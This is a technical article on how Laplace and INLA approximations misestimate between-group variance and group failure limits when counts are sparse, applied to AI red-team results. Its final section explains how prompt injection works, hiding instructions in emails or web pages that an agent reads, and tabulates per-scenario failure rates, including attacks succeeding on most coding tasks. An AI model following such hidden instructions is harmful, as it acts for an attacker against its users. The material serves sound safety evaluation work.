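### An error in σ makes failing groups look safer

The misplaced curve overstates the risk for a group with no failures. When σ is underestimated, the model treats groups as more alike than they are. It therefore pulls the estimate for a group that did fail too far towards the average, which understates that group's risk.

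Suppose a group has 2 failures in 20 trials, an observed rate of 10%, and the typical rate stays fixed at 4.7%. If σ is 2, the group's curve peaks at a failure rate of 9.1%. If the analysis wrongly sets σ to 1, the peak for the same data falls to 7.5%, and at 0.5 it falls to 5.8%. The upper end of the interval from the normal curve also falls, from 29% to 22% and then 13%.

An underestimated σ also pulls groups with no failures up towards the average. For the group with none in 20 trials, the peak rises from 1.5% at σ = 2 to 2.8% at σ = 1. The categories therefore look more alike than they are, and the worst ones look safer than they are. The second error is more dangerous for a safety team, because it hides part of the risk in the categories where the system failed.

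### Which error INLA reduces

At each value of σ, INLA's more refined options correct the position of a group's curve, and some also correct its skewness. In *An Extended Simplified Laplace strategy for Approximate Bayesian inference*, Chiuchiolo, van Niekerk and Rue (2022) describe errors in position and skewness as the weaknesses of the plain Gaussian option. They add a fourth-order term to the simplified Laplace option to capture the curve's shape more accurately.

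How much this helps depends on the option. For the 20-trial group with β and σ known, the corrected mean that R-INLA now uses by default would move the centre from −4.19 to −4.68, slightly past the exact mean of −4.61, and lower the upper limit from 17.8% to 11.7%. This removes most of the error, but the curve is still symmetric and the limit remains above the exact 9.1%. The full Laplace option would give 9.1%, because with a single group and known β and σ there is nothing left to approximate.

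In a real table the groups are linked through β, so the full Laplace option is no longer exact. Rue and colleagues tested it on two related unknowns and found it almost perfect when the link between them was very weak or very strong, with the largest errors when the link was of moderate strength.

None of these options corrects the weights that INLA gives to different values of σ. If the weights favour values that are too small, the group with 2 failures in 20 still looks too safe, even if its curve is accurate at each σ. Rue and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate posterior of σ can be "a bit off" when there is little smoothing or no replication, and say that with vague priors such models come close to having no proper posterior. Ferkingstad and Rue's separate correction uses the improved centres to recalculate the weights.

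The two errors don't always occur together. *Calibrated Bayesian Selection of Schema Subgraphs for Database Question Answering* (2026) fits a hierarchical model with databases as the groups, using one normal curve for all the unknowns, including the logarithms of the σs. The population-level values, including the σs, were close to those from MCMC, but the true posteriors for the effects of individual databases were wider than the normal curve and shifted away from it. Average predictions across databases barely changed. A team that reports only an overall failure rate might therefore miss this problem, though it matters to a team that reports on each attack category.

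Replacing INLA's grid over σ with MCMC doesn't remove the error in σ either if the sampler still uses a Laplace approximation for the groups. *Corrected Integrated Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Latent Gaussian Models* (Lai, Margossian and Sheldon, 2026) points out that such a sampler converges to the approximate posterior, so it gives the wrong answer even with unlimited draws.

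## How large were the errors in published tests?

In simulations with very few yes-or-no observations per group, INLA's estimate of the between-group variance σ² was 25% to 30% lower than the MCMC estimate, while its estimates of average effects were nearly right. Other tests found Laplace methods as good as more exact ones, and one paper recommended against the more exact ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how error was defined and how much information each group contained.

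### Two meanings of accuracy

Khan, Luo and Xi (2021), in *Computing with R-INLA*, reviewed the evidence for using INLA on COVID-19 data and found that researchers define accuracy in two ways. Some call an estimate accurate if it agrees with the MCMC estimate from the same data. Others simulate the data, so they know the true value, and call an estimate accurate if it is close to that value.

Comparing a Laplace approximation with MCMC isolates the approximation error, because both methods estimate the same posterior. A comparison with the true value also includes the effects of sparse data and the prior. An exact calculation can be far from the true value when data are sparse, and an approximate one can be close to it because two errors happen to cancel.

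To measure agreement with MCMC, Khan and colleagues use

percent error = 100 × (INLA mean − MCMC mean) / MCMC standard deviation

where the means and the standard deviation describe the posterior of a single quantity, such as σ. Their benchmarks come from the supplement to Fong and colleagues' paper, which treats errors of up to 20% as acceptable and errors of around 30% as a possible problem. This scale is forgiving when data are sparse, because the posterior is then wide and the same error makes up a smaller share of it.

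### Seven observations per group, then two

Fong and colleagues based their warning about binomial data with few trials on a simulation of 100 groups, each with seven observations. Each observation consisted of one, two, four or eight trials. Ferkingstad and Rue reran the hardest version, with one trial per observation, on 1,000 simulated datasets, and ran MCMC for a million steps on each dataset as the reference.

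The chance of a success varied with the time of the observation. In half of the groups it rose from 0.4% to 62% over the seven observations, and in the other half from 0.7% to 12%, for a group with typical log-odds. A typical group therefore had about 1.3 expected successes in the first half and only 0.3 in the second, so the data were sparse in the sense that matters here. Ferkingstad and Rue also ran 200 datasets with just two observations per group. The table gives the average estimates:

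| | True value | INLA, 7 per group | MCMC, 7 per group | INLA, 2 per group | MCMC, 2 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between-group variance σ² | 1 | 0.705 | 0.946 | 0.667 | 0.956 |
| Intercept | −2.5 | −2.494 | −2.537 | −1.990 | −2.114 |
| Effect of time | 1 | 0.998 | 1.017 | 0.837 | 0.891 |
| Difference between halves | −1 | −1.052 | −1.081 | −1.178 | −1.230 |
| Difference in time effect | −0.5 | −0.486 | −0.482 | −0.423 | −0.427 |

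INLA's estimate of σ² was 25% below the MCMC estimate with seven observations per group and 30% below it with two. On the scale of log(1/σ²), the percent errors were 39 and 36, both above the level that Fong and colleagues considered a possible problem. INLA's 95% intervals for log(1/σ²) contained about 90% of the MCMC draws in both cases. With two observations per group, INLA also understated the uncertainty in σ², with a posterior variance only 39% as large as MCMC's.

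An error of this size moderately changes the amount of borrowing between groups. For a group with an information of 1.8, lowering σ² from 0.946 to 0.705 reduces the weight on the group's own data from about 63% to 56%.

With seven observations per group, the other estimates were close to MCMC, and INLA's average intercept was slightly nearer the true value than MCMC's. With two observations per group, both methods missed the true intercept badly. Converted to success rates, the true intercept was 7.6%, the MCMC estimate was 10.8% and the INLA estimate was 12.0%. Most of that error comes from the prior and the lack of data, not from the approximation. Ferkingstad and Rue had to use tighter priors centred on zero for this version because both INLA and MCMC would fail with vague ones.

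INLA also underestimated σ² when the fitted model was wrong. Ferkingstad and Rue simulated groups that differed in their time trends as well as their overall level, then fitted a model that allowed only the level to differ. INLA's estimate of σ² was 16% to 32% lower than the MCMC estimate in all six versions of this test. They developed a correction that closed nearly all of the gap in the main simulation.

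### A large σ, and counts near zero

Ferkingstad and Rue also used data from a clinical trial of two drugs for toenail infection, in which doctors rated the infections of 294 patients as severe or not at up to seven visits. Patients differed very widely, with an estimated σ of about 4. Ferkingstad and Rue report that INLA underestimated σ² "quite severely", but they show the gap only in a graph. Stringer and Bilodeau fitted the same data by adaptive quadrature and found that the estimates kept changing until they used about 11 points, whereas a Laplace approximation uses one.

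In another test, Ferkingstad and Rue drew 300 counts from a Poisson distribution, which models the number of events when there is no fixed number of trials. They kept σ² at 1 and lowered the average count until most counts were zero. As the counts shrank, INLA's posterior for the variance moved further from the MCMC result. The test is relevant to rare failures because a binomial count with many trials and a very low failure rate behaves almost exactly like a Poisson count. Ferkingstad and Rue call the example extreme and expect real data to be less extreme.

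Ferkingstad and Rue also judged that INLA needed no correction with more than about ten trials per observation, in a model where groups differed in both level and time trend. Each group had seven observations, so this means more than 70 trials per group. The success rates were also far from tiny, so at ten trials per observation a typical group would have an information of about 7 in one half of the data and 3 in the other. A group with a failure rate of 0.1% would need thousands of trials to reach even the lower figure. The ten-trial threshold is also a rough judgment, since they give detailed results only for two trials per observation.

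### Errors that more groups do not remove

Joe (2008), in *Accuracy of Laplace approximation for discrete response mixed models*, calculated the bias that the approximation leaves no matter how many groups there are. The bias depended most on how coarse the outcome was. Yes-or-no outcomes produced more bias than counts, and counts produced more when most of them were near zero. The bias shrank as group size increased, and Joe considered the approximation often adequate even for small groups. According to Stringer and Bilodeau, Joe studied groups of two to nine observations and found that five quadrature points removed essentially all of the bias, while three gave intermediate results.

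*Exact Gradient Evaluation for Adaptive Quadrature Approximate Marginal Likelihood in Mixed Models* (2023) cites Joe's paper as evidence that the approximation "may fail dramatically" in some models. Joe's own verdict is milder, but the two are compatible because the bias depends heavily on the type of outcome and the size of the groups.

Benedetti, Platt and Atherton (2014), in *Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Binary Data*, show how this bias compares with ordinary sampling error. They simulated 424 combinations of sample size, group size, σ, effect size and outcome rate, with 250 datasets for each. They then fitted each dataset by adaptive quadrature and by PQL, the rougher relative of the Laplace approximation. The table shows how far the estimates of σ² were from the truth when the same 1,500 observations came in different numbers of groups:

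| Groups | Observations per group | Median error in σ², quadrature | Median error in σ², PQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 250 | 48% | 43% |
| 75 | 20 | 16% | 26% |
| 150 | 10 | 14% | 33% |
| 300 | 5 | 15% | 47% |
| 750 | 2 | 16% | 72% |

With six groups, both methods were wrong by almost half, because six groups are too few to estimate well how much groups vary. PQL did slightly better than quadrature. With 750 groups of two, quadrature's error fell to 16%, but PQL's rose to 72%. A test with few groups can therefore make a crude approximation look as good as an accurate one, because sampling error hides the difference. The error of a Laplace approximation would probably fall between the two columns, but Benedetti and colleagues didn't test it.

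Quadrature's more accurate integration also helped much less when outcomes were rare, at least at these sample sizes. The median error in σ² was 20% with quadrature and 41% with PQL when half of the observations were successes, but 56% and 62% when only 5% were. At the 5% rate, quadrature failed to converge in 32% of the fits, compared with 8% for PQL.

### Rare events where quadrature did no better

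The most favourable result for the Laplace approximation comes from *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature* (Ju, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which tested it on simulated meta-analyses with so few events that it ought to struggle. Each meta-analysis combined four to ten clinical studies of the same treatment. Only 1% of patients in the control arms had the event of interest, and half of the control arms had fewer than about 29 patients, so an average meta-analysis had about three events among all its controls.

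Ju and colleagues varied the true odds ratio, which is the odds of the event with treatment divided by the odds without it, from 1 to 5. They also varied the standard deviation of its logarithm between studies from 0.2 to 1. For each of the 25 combinations, they simulated 20,000 meta-analyses and fitted five models by three methods. When the treatment had no average effect and studies differed little, the ranges across the five models were:

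| | Laplace | Seven-point quadrature | PQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits that converged | 100% | 87% to 99% | 16% to 100% |
| Estimated odds ratio of 250 or more (truth: 1) | 0% to 0.3% | 1% to 15% | 0.1% to 84% |

Laplace also had the smallest share of estimates wrong by more than 50%, and its confidence intervals tended to contain the true odds ratio more often. Ju and colleagues concluded that neither quadrature nor PQL is worth using for rare events.

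This is good evidence that the Laplace approximation is a practical choice for estimating a pooled odds ratio from a handful of small studies, but weak evidence that it computes the integrals accurately. Quadrature brings an estimate closer to the exact maximum of the likelihood, which can be far from the truth when there are three control events. Some of the very large odds ratios may also come from a failed search for that maximum. The software may have contributed, because Ju and colleagues used two R packages, lme4 and GLMMadaptive, and lme4 offers quadrature only for models with one random term per group.

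They advise having "at least 10 total events in both arms" before using these models. The wording is ambiguous, but the way they sorted their results shows that they mean at least ten events in each arm, summed across all studies. At a 1% event rate, it would take about 1,000 control patients, on average, to see ten events in the control arm. The threshold is deliberately cautious, since errors were also much smaller when one arm had ten or more events and the other had five to nine. Below that, most estimates were wrong by more than 50%, whichever method they used.

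These figures leave out the sparsest data. Ju and colleagues dropped every simulated meta-analysis with no events at all in one of its arms, because none of the three methods gives a finite odds ratio in that case.

### Cluster trials where INLA matched MCMC

*Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* (Aloufi, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested INLA on simulated medical studies that assign whole clusters of patients to a treatment, such as all the patients of one ambulance station. Each simulated study had 8 or 12 clusters and between 100 and 10,000 patients, and each setting was simulated 100 times. INLA estimated the treatment effect about as accurately as MCMC runs of 10,000 to 100,000 draws, and much faster. The paper recommends INLA for yes-or-no outcomes at every sample size.

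That recommendation includes studies with 100 patients, where none of the methods was consistently accurate. Aloufi and colleagues attribute this to how little information so few yes-or-no outcomes provide. INLA still matched MCMC in these studies, but only because MCMC wasn't consistently accurate either.

Their outcomes were also common. In a typical cluster, 73% of untreated patients and 95% of treated patients had the outcome. The variance between clusters was only 0.1 or 0.2, compared with 1 in Ferkingstad and Rue's main simulation and about 16 in the toenail data.

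### Why the verdicts differ

An approximation can be accurate by one of the two definitions and inaccurate by the other on the same data. Khan and colleagues simulated COVID-19 case counts for 296 districts of Milwaukee County and fitted them with both INLA and MCMC. When the districts varied independently, the two methods agreed closely, and the percent error for the precision of the district effects (1/σ²) was almost always below 1%.

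Khan and colleagues then added a spatial term that made neighbouring districts similar. INLA failed on four of the 100 datasets. On 38 of the other 96, its error for the precision of the independent effects exceeded 30% in either direction, even though they had chosen the full Laplace option. But in most of the cases where INLA and MCMC disagreed strongly, INLA was closer to the truth, so a researcher who used MCMC as the standard would count those datasets against the more accurate method.

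INLA also made some very large errors in this model. The true precision of the spatial term was 1, but INLA's largest estimate was 731,764. MCMC often did badly too, with a quarter of its estimates above 1,600, which suggests that the default priors were partly responsible. Some of INLA's results changed drastically with the software version and operating system, so an error measured on one computer may not occur on another.

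Priors can even change whether an estimate falls above or below the true value. Grilli and Innocenti (2017), in *Fitting logistic multilevel models with crossed random effects*, simulated yes-or-no data in which each observation belonged to two groupings, such as both a school and a neighbourhood. INLA generally overestimated the variances, while maximum likelihood with a Laplace approximation generally underestimated them when the true variance was 0.25. With ten groups in each grouping and one observation for each pair of groups, maximum likelihood estimated a variance of exactly zero in about a quarter of the datasets. INLA's estimate was more than eight times the true value in 4% to 11% of them, depending on the prior.

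Both methods rely on Laplace approximations, so the approximation alone can't explain why they erred in opposite directions. Maximum likelihood tends to underestimate variances when there are few groups, even when the integrals are computed exactly, and INLA's priors keep its estimates away from zero. Grilli and Innocenti also fitted a well-known dataset on salamander mating. A benchmark method estimated the two σs as 1.12 and 1.18. INLA gave 1.10 and 1.17 with one prior, and 1.02 and 1.10 with another. Changing the prior moved the estimates more than the approximation appears to have.

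The tests also differed in how difficult they were for the approximation. In Aloufi and colleagues' smallest studies, a treated cluster had an information of about 0.6, similar to the groups in Ferkingstad and Rue's simulation, but 1/σ² was 5 or 10 instead of 1, which kept each cluster's curve close to normal. Ju and colleagues' control arms were just as sparse, with an information of about 0.3 in an arm of 29 patients. But each meta-analysis had at most ten studies, so the errors in the integrals could add up very little, and sampling error was very large. Ferkingstad and Rue had 100 groups and compared INLA directly with MCMC, so the error in σ² was easy to see.

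Finally, the tests scored different quantities. Ju and colleagues scored the pooled odds ratio and Aloufi and colleagues scored the treatment effect, both of which are average effects. INLA also estimated average effects well in Ferkingstad and Rue's main simulation, so their test would have counted as a success for INLA too if they had looked only at those.

Accuracy on one output doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. In Khan and colleagues' data without a spatial term, INLA and MCMC agreed closely on the precision. Khan and colleagues also used each method to choose between the correct model and the spatial one, based on WAIC, a score that estimates how well a model would predict new data. MCMC chose the correct model for 54 of 99 datasets, and INLA never did. For a team that uses INLA because it can compare many models quickly, this result matters more than a small error in σ.

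None of these tests scored the interval for an individual group. A test that scores only σ² and average effects wouldn't reveal an error like the doubled upper limit for the group with no failures in 20 trials.

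## How can a bad approximation be detected and repaired?

Analysts can test a Laplace approximation on their own failure counts, without relying on published simulations. The area under a group's curve is hard to calculate, but a computer can find the curve's height at any point almost instantly and compare it with the fitted normal curve. If the two don't match, repairs range from adding one term to a formula to replacing the approximation. With up to a few hundred groups, replacing it usually takes seconds or minutes.

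### Scoring each group

Hamasha (2026), in *A reproducible, diagnostic-guided hybrid Laplace workflow for generalized linear mixed models*, turns this comparison into a score for each group. Distances from the peak are measured in standard deviations of the fitted normal curve, so the logarithm of a perfectly normal curve falls by t²/2 at distance t. For groups with a single unknown, the score has three ingredients:

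- *Skewness* is the size of the third derivative at the peak. For binomial counts, this is the skewness formula given earlier, without its sign.
- *Kurtosis* is the size of the fourth derivative at the peak, which reflects how heavy or light the tails are.
- *Shape mismatch* is the average gap between the true log curve and the normal one at eight points, between half a standard deviation and two standard deviations from the peak.

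To compute the score, Hamasha divides each ingredient by its median across groups and averages the results. The test used groups of four, six and eight trials with every possible number of events, 21 cases in all, in a population with a typical event rate of 1.8% and a σ of 3. Ranking the cases by score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the error in their log integrals, with a Spearman correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings). The three groups with no events had the three highest scores.

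Hamasha then flagged the seven groups that scored above 1.5 and recalculated their integrals with 15-point quadrature, which cut their mean error from 0.0527 to 0.000135. But the 14 unflagged groups had a mean error of 0.041, only about a fifth below the flagged groups' original mean. Correcting a third of the groups therefore removed only about 40% of the total error.

The score also compares groups only with each other. If every group in a table had no failures in 20 trials, every group would score 1 and none would be flagged, however poor the approximation. The raw skewness is more informative here. With a mean log-odds of −3 and σ = 2, it is 0.71 for a group with no failures in 20 trials, compared with 0.15 for card disclosure in the earlier example.

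In a second test, on Poisson counts, the correlation was only 0.35, and Hamasha warns against reusing a threshold from one kind of data on another. The recommended calibration compares the score with accurate integrals for at least 30 groups, or for all of them if there are fewer. A team with 20 attack categories would therefore calculate all 20 integrals accurately to learn which ones needed it. Scoring and selective correction also took longer than using quadrature for every group. On the 21 binary cases, it took 0.0086 seconds, compared with 0.0069 for quadrature and 0.0040 for the Laplace approximation. Hamasha expects selective correction to save time only where each accurate integral is slow to compute.

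### Reweighting draws from the normal curve

Lovick, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling*, use *importance sampling* to check the approximation. They draw K random values from the fitted normal curve and give each a weight w, the height of the true curve at that value divided by the height of the normal one. The *effective sample size* is then

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

If the curves match, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is K. If a few draws have most of the weight, the effective sample size is much smaller than K. Lovick and colleagues consider one above about half of K good.

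Repeating the check at different values of σ shows where the approximation fails. Lovick and colleagues tried this on a deliberately difficult model with ten unknowns, whose likelihood flattens out at extreme values much as it does for a group with no failures. The effective sample size was close to K when the unknowns had a narrow spread, but with a wide spread it fell below 1% of K and the error in the log-likelihood grew to about 20.

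The check can give a false alarm when it covers many unknowns at once. In a simulated test with 400 students and 100 questions, the effective sample size was only 10% of K, because each of the 500 unknowns had a slightly inaccurate curve and the small mismatches multiplied. Yet the estimate of mean ability was 0.078, almost the same as Stan's 0.074, and the standard deviation was 0.11 in both cases.

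*Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) avoids this by checking one group at a time. It uses a related measure, Pareto k̂, which describes how heavy the tail of the largest weights is, and accepts a group's approximation if k̂ is below 0.7.

A good score doesn't guarantee an accurate interval, though. The normal curve nearly doubles the upper limit for the group with 20 clean trials at σ = 2, but with 5,000 draws the effective sample size would typically be a little under 90% of K, which easily passes the check. The score is high because the two curves overlap well overall and few draws fall in the upper tail, where the curves differ most.

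Checks based on the area under the curve have the same weakness. Ruli, Sartori and Ventura (2016), in *Improved Laplace Approximation for Marginal Likelihoods*, calculate a factor that corrects the Laplace integral, and suggest that a factor close to 1 indicates a nearly normal curve. For the 20-trial group, the factor is 0.992, despite the doubled upper limit. McDonald and Campbell (2024), in *A probabilistic diagnostic for Laplace approximations*, construct a 95% interval for the true curve's area from its values at a modest number of points. They reject the approximation if the Laplace area lies outside that interval. They designed the test to tolerate small departures from normality, since almost no real curve is exactly normal.

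The weights are more useful for repairing the interval than for deciding whether it needs repair. Reweighting the same 5,000 draws would lower the 20-trial group's upper limit to about 9.1%. The average weight also corrects the group's integral, and therefore the evidence about σ. Lai and colleagues build this correction into an MCMC sampler for parameters such as σ and prove that the result converges to the exact posterior as the number of draws per step grows. When they reused a fixed set of 64 points, they still found large errors in some cases. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for groups of yes-or-no outcomes, which takes about 128 evaluations of the curve per group for each posterior draw.

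### Correcting the posterior of σ in INLA

Ferkingstad and Rue's correction for INLA's underestimate of σ² adds a single term to the log posterior of σ.

As before, x stands for β and all the u terms together. Call the normal distribution that INLA fits to x at each value of σ q, with centre μ and precision matrix Q, the many-dimensional version of the curvature H. On the log scale, INLA's approximate posterior for σ is then

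log p(σ | y) ≈ log p(μ, σ, y) − log q(μ) + constant

Since μ is the centre of q, log q(μ) is simply ½ log|Q| plus a constant. INLA's second Laplace step then produces better means, μ̃. Ferkingstad and Rue keep Q but move the centre of the normal distribution to μ̃. The log height of the moved distribution at the old centre μ is

½ log|Q| − ½(μ−μ̃)′Q(μ−μ̃) + constant

Subtracting this expression instead of log q(μ) adds a new term to the log posterior of σ:

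C(σ) = ½(μ−μ̃)′Q(μ−μ̃)

With a single unknown, C is half the squared distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. The centres tend to be further apart at large σ, where the curves are more lopsided, so the correction usually shifts weight towards larger values of σ. Ferkingstad and Rue call this a *copula* correction, after a general technique for changing the distributions of individual variables while preserving the dependence between them. They also derived a version that corrects for skewness, but it made no appreciable difference.

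R-INLA's correction includes only β and other average effects. Ferkingstad and Rue found that the u terms mostly added noise. They can also make the result worse. For the 20-trial group at σ = 2, the group's own u term would raise its approximate integral by about 5%, when the integral is already 0.8% too high. As a further safeguard, the software shrinks large corrections so that C never exceeds 10 per average effect in the model.

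These are the average estimates of σ² in the simulations with 100 groups, where the true value was 1:

| | INLA | INLA with correction | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven observations per group | 0.705 | 0.952 | 0.946 |
| Two observations per group | 0.667 | 1.104 | 0.956 |

With seven observations per group, the correction removed almost the entire gap and raised the median running time only from 2.4 to 2.7 seconds. With two observations per group, it overshot, giving a posterior variance for σ² twice that from MCMC. The corrected estimate was still close on the log(1/σ²) scale, at 0.358 compared with 0.392 from MCMC, which suggests that the overshoot came mostly from an upper tail for σ² that was too long.

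The correction also worked fairly well when the fitted model was wrong, leaving σ² 2% to 8% below the MCMC estimate across six versions of that test. In simulations based on the toenail trial, it was very accurate for σ below 4 but increasingly fell short above that. The correction doesn't change the shape of any group's curve at a given σ, so a group with no failures can still have an upper limit that is too high.

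### Adding quadrature points

Adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature starts from the same peak û and curvature H as the Laplace approximation, but evaluates the true curve at several points around the peak:

L_g ≈ (1/√H) · Σ_j w_j · exp(g(û + z_j/√H))

The positions z_j and weights w_j come from standard tables. With one point, z is 0 and w is √(2π), which gives the Laplace formula.

Adding quadrature points doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. For the group with 20 clean trials at σ = 2, the estimated integral is 0.8% too high with one point, 2.8% too low with three, 0.6% too low with five and 0.1% too high with seven. One point, which is the Laplace approximation, does better than three here because two of its errors nearly cancel. An analyst should therefore keep adding points until the results stop changing, and shouldn't use the difference between one point and three to measure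 the Laplace error.

Stringer and Bilodeau prove bounds on the error in terms of m, the number of trials per group. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m with one to three quadrature points, 1/m² with four to six, and 1/m³ with seven to nine. They also prove that quadrature eventually fails as data accumulate if the points don't move with the peak, because each group's curve narrows until it falls between the points.

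Quadrature is fast when each group has one unknown. In timings from *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016), 320,000 one-dimensional integrals took 2.2 seconds with 30 points each and 19.4 seconds with 1,000. That many integrals would cover 200 groups at every combination of 40 values of β and 40 values of σ.

The number of evaluations rises steeply when each group has several unknowns, because the points form a grid with one dimension per unknown. Fifteen points per dimension means 225 evaluations for two unknowns and about 760,000 for five. Bianconcini used five points per dimension in a model with three unknowns per subject, but only three in a model with five. Ordinary quadrature is also impractical for models with overlapping groupings, because the integral doesn't split by group.

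### Allowing the curve to be lopsided

Another repair replaces the normal curve with a skewed one, as INLA's simplified Laplace option does. Chiuchiolo and colleagues used simulated data to compare that option with the full Laplace option, MCMC and their own fourth-order extension of it. With ten yes-or-no observations, the simplified option clearly misplaced the peak and the extension came much closer. Both were moderately inaccurate in the right tail, which would matter for an upper limit. The full Laplace option matched MCMC. By 100 observations, the differences were minor.

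*Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions* (2024) offers a correction for any symmetric approximation. The correction pairs each point with its mirror image across the centre, then divides the probability that the approximation gives the pair in proportion to the true posterior's height at the two points. For the group with 20 clean trials, this lowers the upper limit from 17.8% to about 9.4%, close to the exact 9.1%. The paper also reports better accuracy in a hierarchical model with 62 unknowns for contraceptive use among 30,524 women.

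For hierarchical models, *Variational inference for hierarchical models with conditional scale and skewness corrections* (2025) corrects the skewness of each group's curve separately, for given values of the shared parameters. In a model with yes-or-no outcomes and one unknown per group, this brought the group estimates much closer to the MCMC results than a single correction applied to all the unknowns at the end. The estimates of the shared parameters also became more accurate, probably because they depend closely on the group estimates.

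Methods that use only derivatives at the peak can't detect features far from it. Lovick and colleagues used the fourth derivative to fit a heavier-tailed curve, which cut the error in the log of the overall integral from −0.97 to −0.10 in a model with 50 unknowns. With 150 unknowns, the correction overshot, changing the error from −1.80 to +0.61. It couldn't repair the approximation for the model whose likelihood flattened at extreme values, because the curve looked normal near its peak.

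### How MCMC can fail

MCMC doesn't assume a shape for any group's curve, but the sampler has to reach all parts of the posterior. This is difficult when the data don't determine σ well. The u terms must all lie close to zero when σ is small but can spread out when it is large, so the posterior of a u term plotted against log σ looks like a funnel with a narrow neck at small σ.

Stan's sampler simulates the path of a particle through the space of unknowns in small steps. Steps that suit the wide part of the funnel are too long for the neck, where the simulated path can veer away from the correct one. Stan reports this as a *divergence*. Divergences in the neck mean that the sampler is probably missing small values of σ, and so overestimating how much the groups differ and sharing too little information between them. Running the same sampler for longer doesn't reliably fix this.

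The usual solution is a *non-centred* version of the model. The sampler draws a standard normal variable v_g and sets u_g = σ·v_g, instead of drawing u_g directly. The model is the same, but the prior spread of v_g does not depend on σ, which removes the funnel when groups have little data.

Lovick and colleagues drew 8,000 samples from each of two standard hierarchical models, one with 8 schools and one with 85 counties. The outcomes were normally distributed rather than binary, but the funnel arises in the same way. Switching to non-centred versions raised the effective sample size for the worst-estimated unknown from 16 to 1,149 in the schools model and from 4 to 3,367 in the counties model. The non-centred runs took 44 and 62 seconds on a GPU.

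The non-centred form suits groups with few failures. The data for a group like backup deletion, with 83 failures in 180 attempts, determine u_g quite precisely, so v_g has to change whenever σ changes. The centred form can work better for such a group, and a model can use different forms for different groups. Neither form removes correlations that come from the data. Lovick and colleagues got an effective sample size of only 156 for a model of stock-market volatility, even with the non-centred form.

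### What to run with ten to a few hundred groups

For a table where each trial belongs to one group, the best choice is quadrature for the groups and a grid over β and σ. The analyst calculates every group's integral at each grid point, multiplies the integrals together and by the priors, and rescales the products to sum to one across the grid. Each group's posterior is the average of its exact curves at the grid points, weighted by the posterior probability of each point. This method uses no normal approximation for any group, and it avoids the funnel by integrating out the u terms.

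Thirty points per group and a 40-by-40 grid are a reasonable start. The analyst should then double the number of points, refine the grid and extend its edges, repeating this until the estimates and upper limits no longer change noticeably. The priors need a separate check, because when counts are sparse, the estimate of σ can depend on them even if the integrals are accurate.

When trials belong to several groupings at once, MCMC with non-centred parameters is the better default. The analyst should run several chains from different starting points, check that they agree, investigate any divergences, and check the effective sample size for σ and for each reported failure rate. The model of 400 students and 100 questions is structured much like a table of AI systems and prompts. MCMC took 102 seconds to fit its 30,012 answers, while Lovick and colleagues' Laplace method took 58 minutes, although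 that method also calculated a quantity for comparing models.

A team that uses the Laplace approximation to compare many groupings quickly should use quadrature or MCMC to refit the models it is seriously considering before choosing between them or reporting an upper limit. If it must use R-INLA, it should use the full Laplace option for the groups and the copula correction for σ, and record both settings and the software version.

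## Are small red-team samples sparse enough to cause these errors?

Many small red-team samples are sparse enough, at least when a system's defences work well. In one Anthropic test with 200 attempts per scenario, the average was 0.14 failures per scenario, fewer than in the simulation where INLA's estimate of σ² was 25% below the MCMC estimate. Tests in which attackers often succeed are not sparse, so the approximation should cause little error there. The comparison with published simulations is rough, though, because red-team scenarios seem to vary far more than the simulated groups did.

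### Failures per scenario in a 2026 system card

Developers publish a model's safety tests in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is one of the few with enough detail to work out how sparse the tests were. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 broke attack results down by type of environment, and other developers' cards did not. The figures here come from one company and may not be typical.

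Most of the tests below measure *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read during a task, such as an email or a web page. A trial counts as a failure if the agent follows the instruction. The last column is the number of trials per group multiplied by the test's overall failure rate.

| Test | Groups × trials per group | Failure rate | Expected failures per group |
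|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful election requests | 300 prompts × 1 | 0.33% | 0.003 |
| Gray Swan injection benchmark | 37 scenarios × about 193 | 0.07% | 0.14 |
| Injection, computer use | 14 scenarios × 200 | 0.07% | 0.14 |
| Injection, browser use | 110 scenarios × 10 | 2.64% | 0.26 |
| Malicious coding requests | 61 prompts × 10 | 9.7% | 0.97 |
| Injection, coding, with extra safeguards | 40 scenarios × 200 | 2.05% | 4.1 |
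| Injection, coding, without them | 40 scenarios × 200 | 9.26% | 18.5 |

The lowest failure rates are based on very few failures: one in the election test, two in the 2,800 computer-use attempts, and five in the 7,124 runs of the benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions. The browser test produced 29 failures in 1,100 attempts, and none when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards.

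The number of attempts is a poor guide to sparsity. The computer-use and coding tests both used 200 attempts per scenario, but the expected failures per scenario were 0.14 for computer use and 18.5 for coding. Sparsity depends on the attacker as well as the system. When Gray Swan ran a stronger version of its automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, the failure rate without extra safeguards rose from 9.26% to 56.87%, or about 114 failures per scenario.

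Merging groups does not help much, because the failure counts are still small. Merging all 37 scenarios of the Gray Swan benchmark gives five failures in total, and merging the 14 computer-use scenarios gives two.

### Translating the simulations into red-team terms

To compare these tests with Ferkingstad and Rue's simulation, which had seven yes-or-no observations per group, we calculate the information in a typical group, with u = 0. The observation times t ran from −3 to 3. The log-odds of success were −2.5 + t in the first half of the data and −3.5 + 0.5t in the second. Adding up p(1−p) over the seven times, where p is the probability of success, gives an information per group of 0.73 in the first half and 0.28 in the second.

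A red-team group with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 730 trials to match the denser half of the simulation and about 280 to match the sparser half. Even with that many trials per group, the Laplace approximation would underestimate σ².

The same conversion works for the remark that INLA needs no correction above about ten trials per observation. That means ten times as much information, or roughly three to seven expected failures per group when failures are rare. The table shows how many trials this takes:

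| Failure rate | Trials per group to match the simulation where INLA erred | Trials per group to match the ten-trial remark |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 to 8 | 32 to 81 |
| 1% | 29 to 74 | 290 to 740 |
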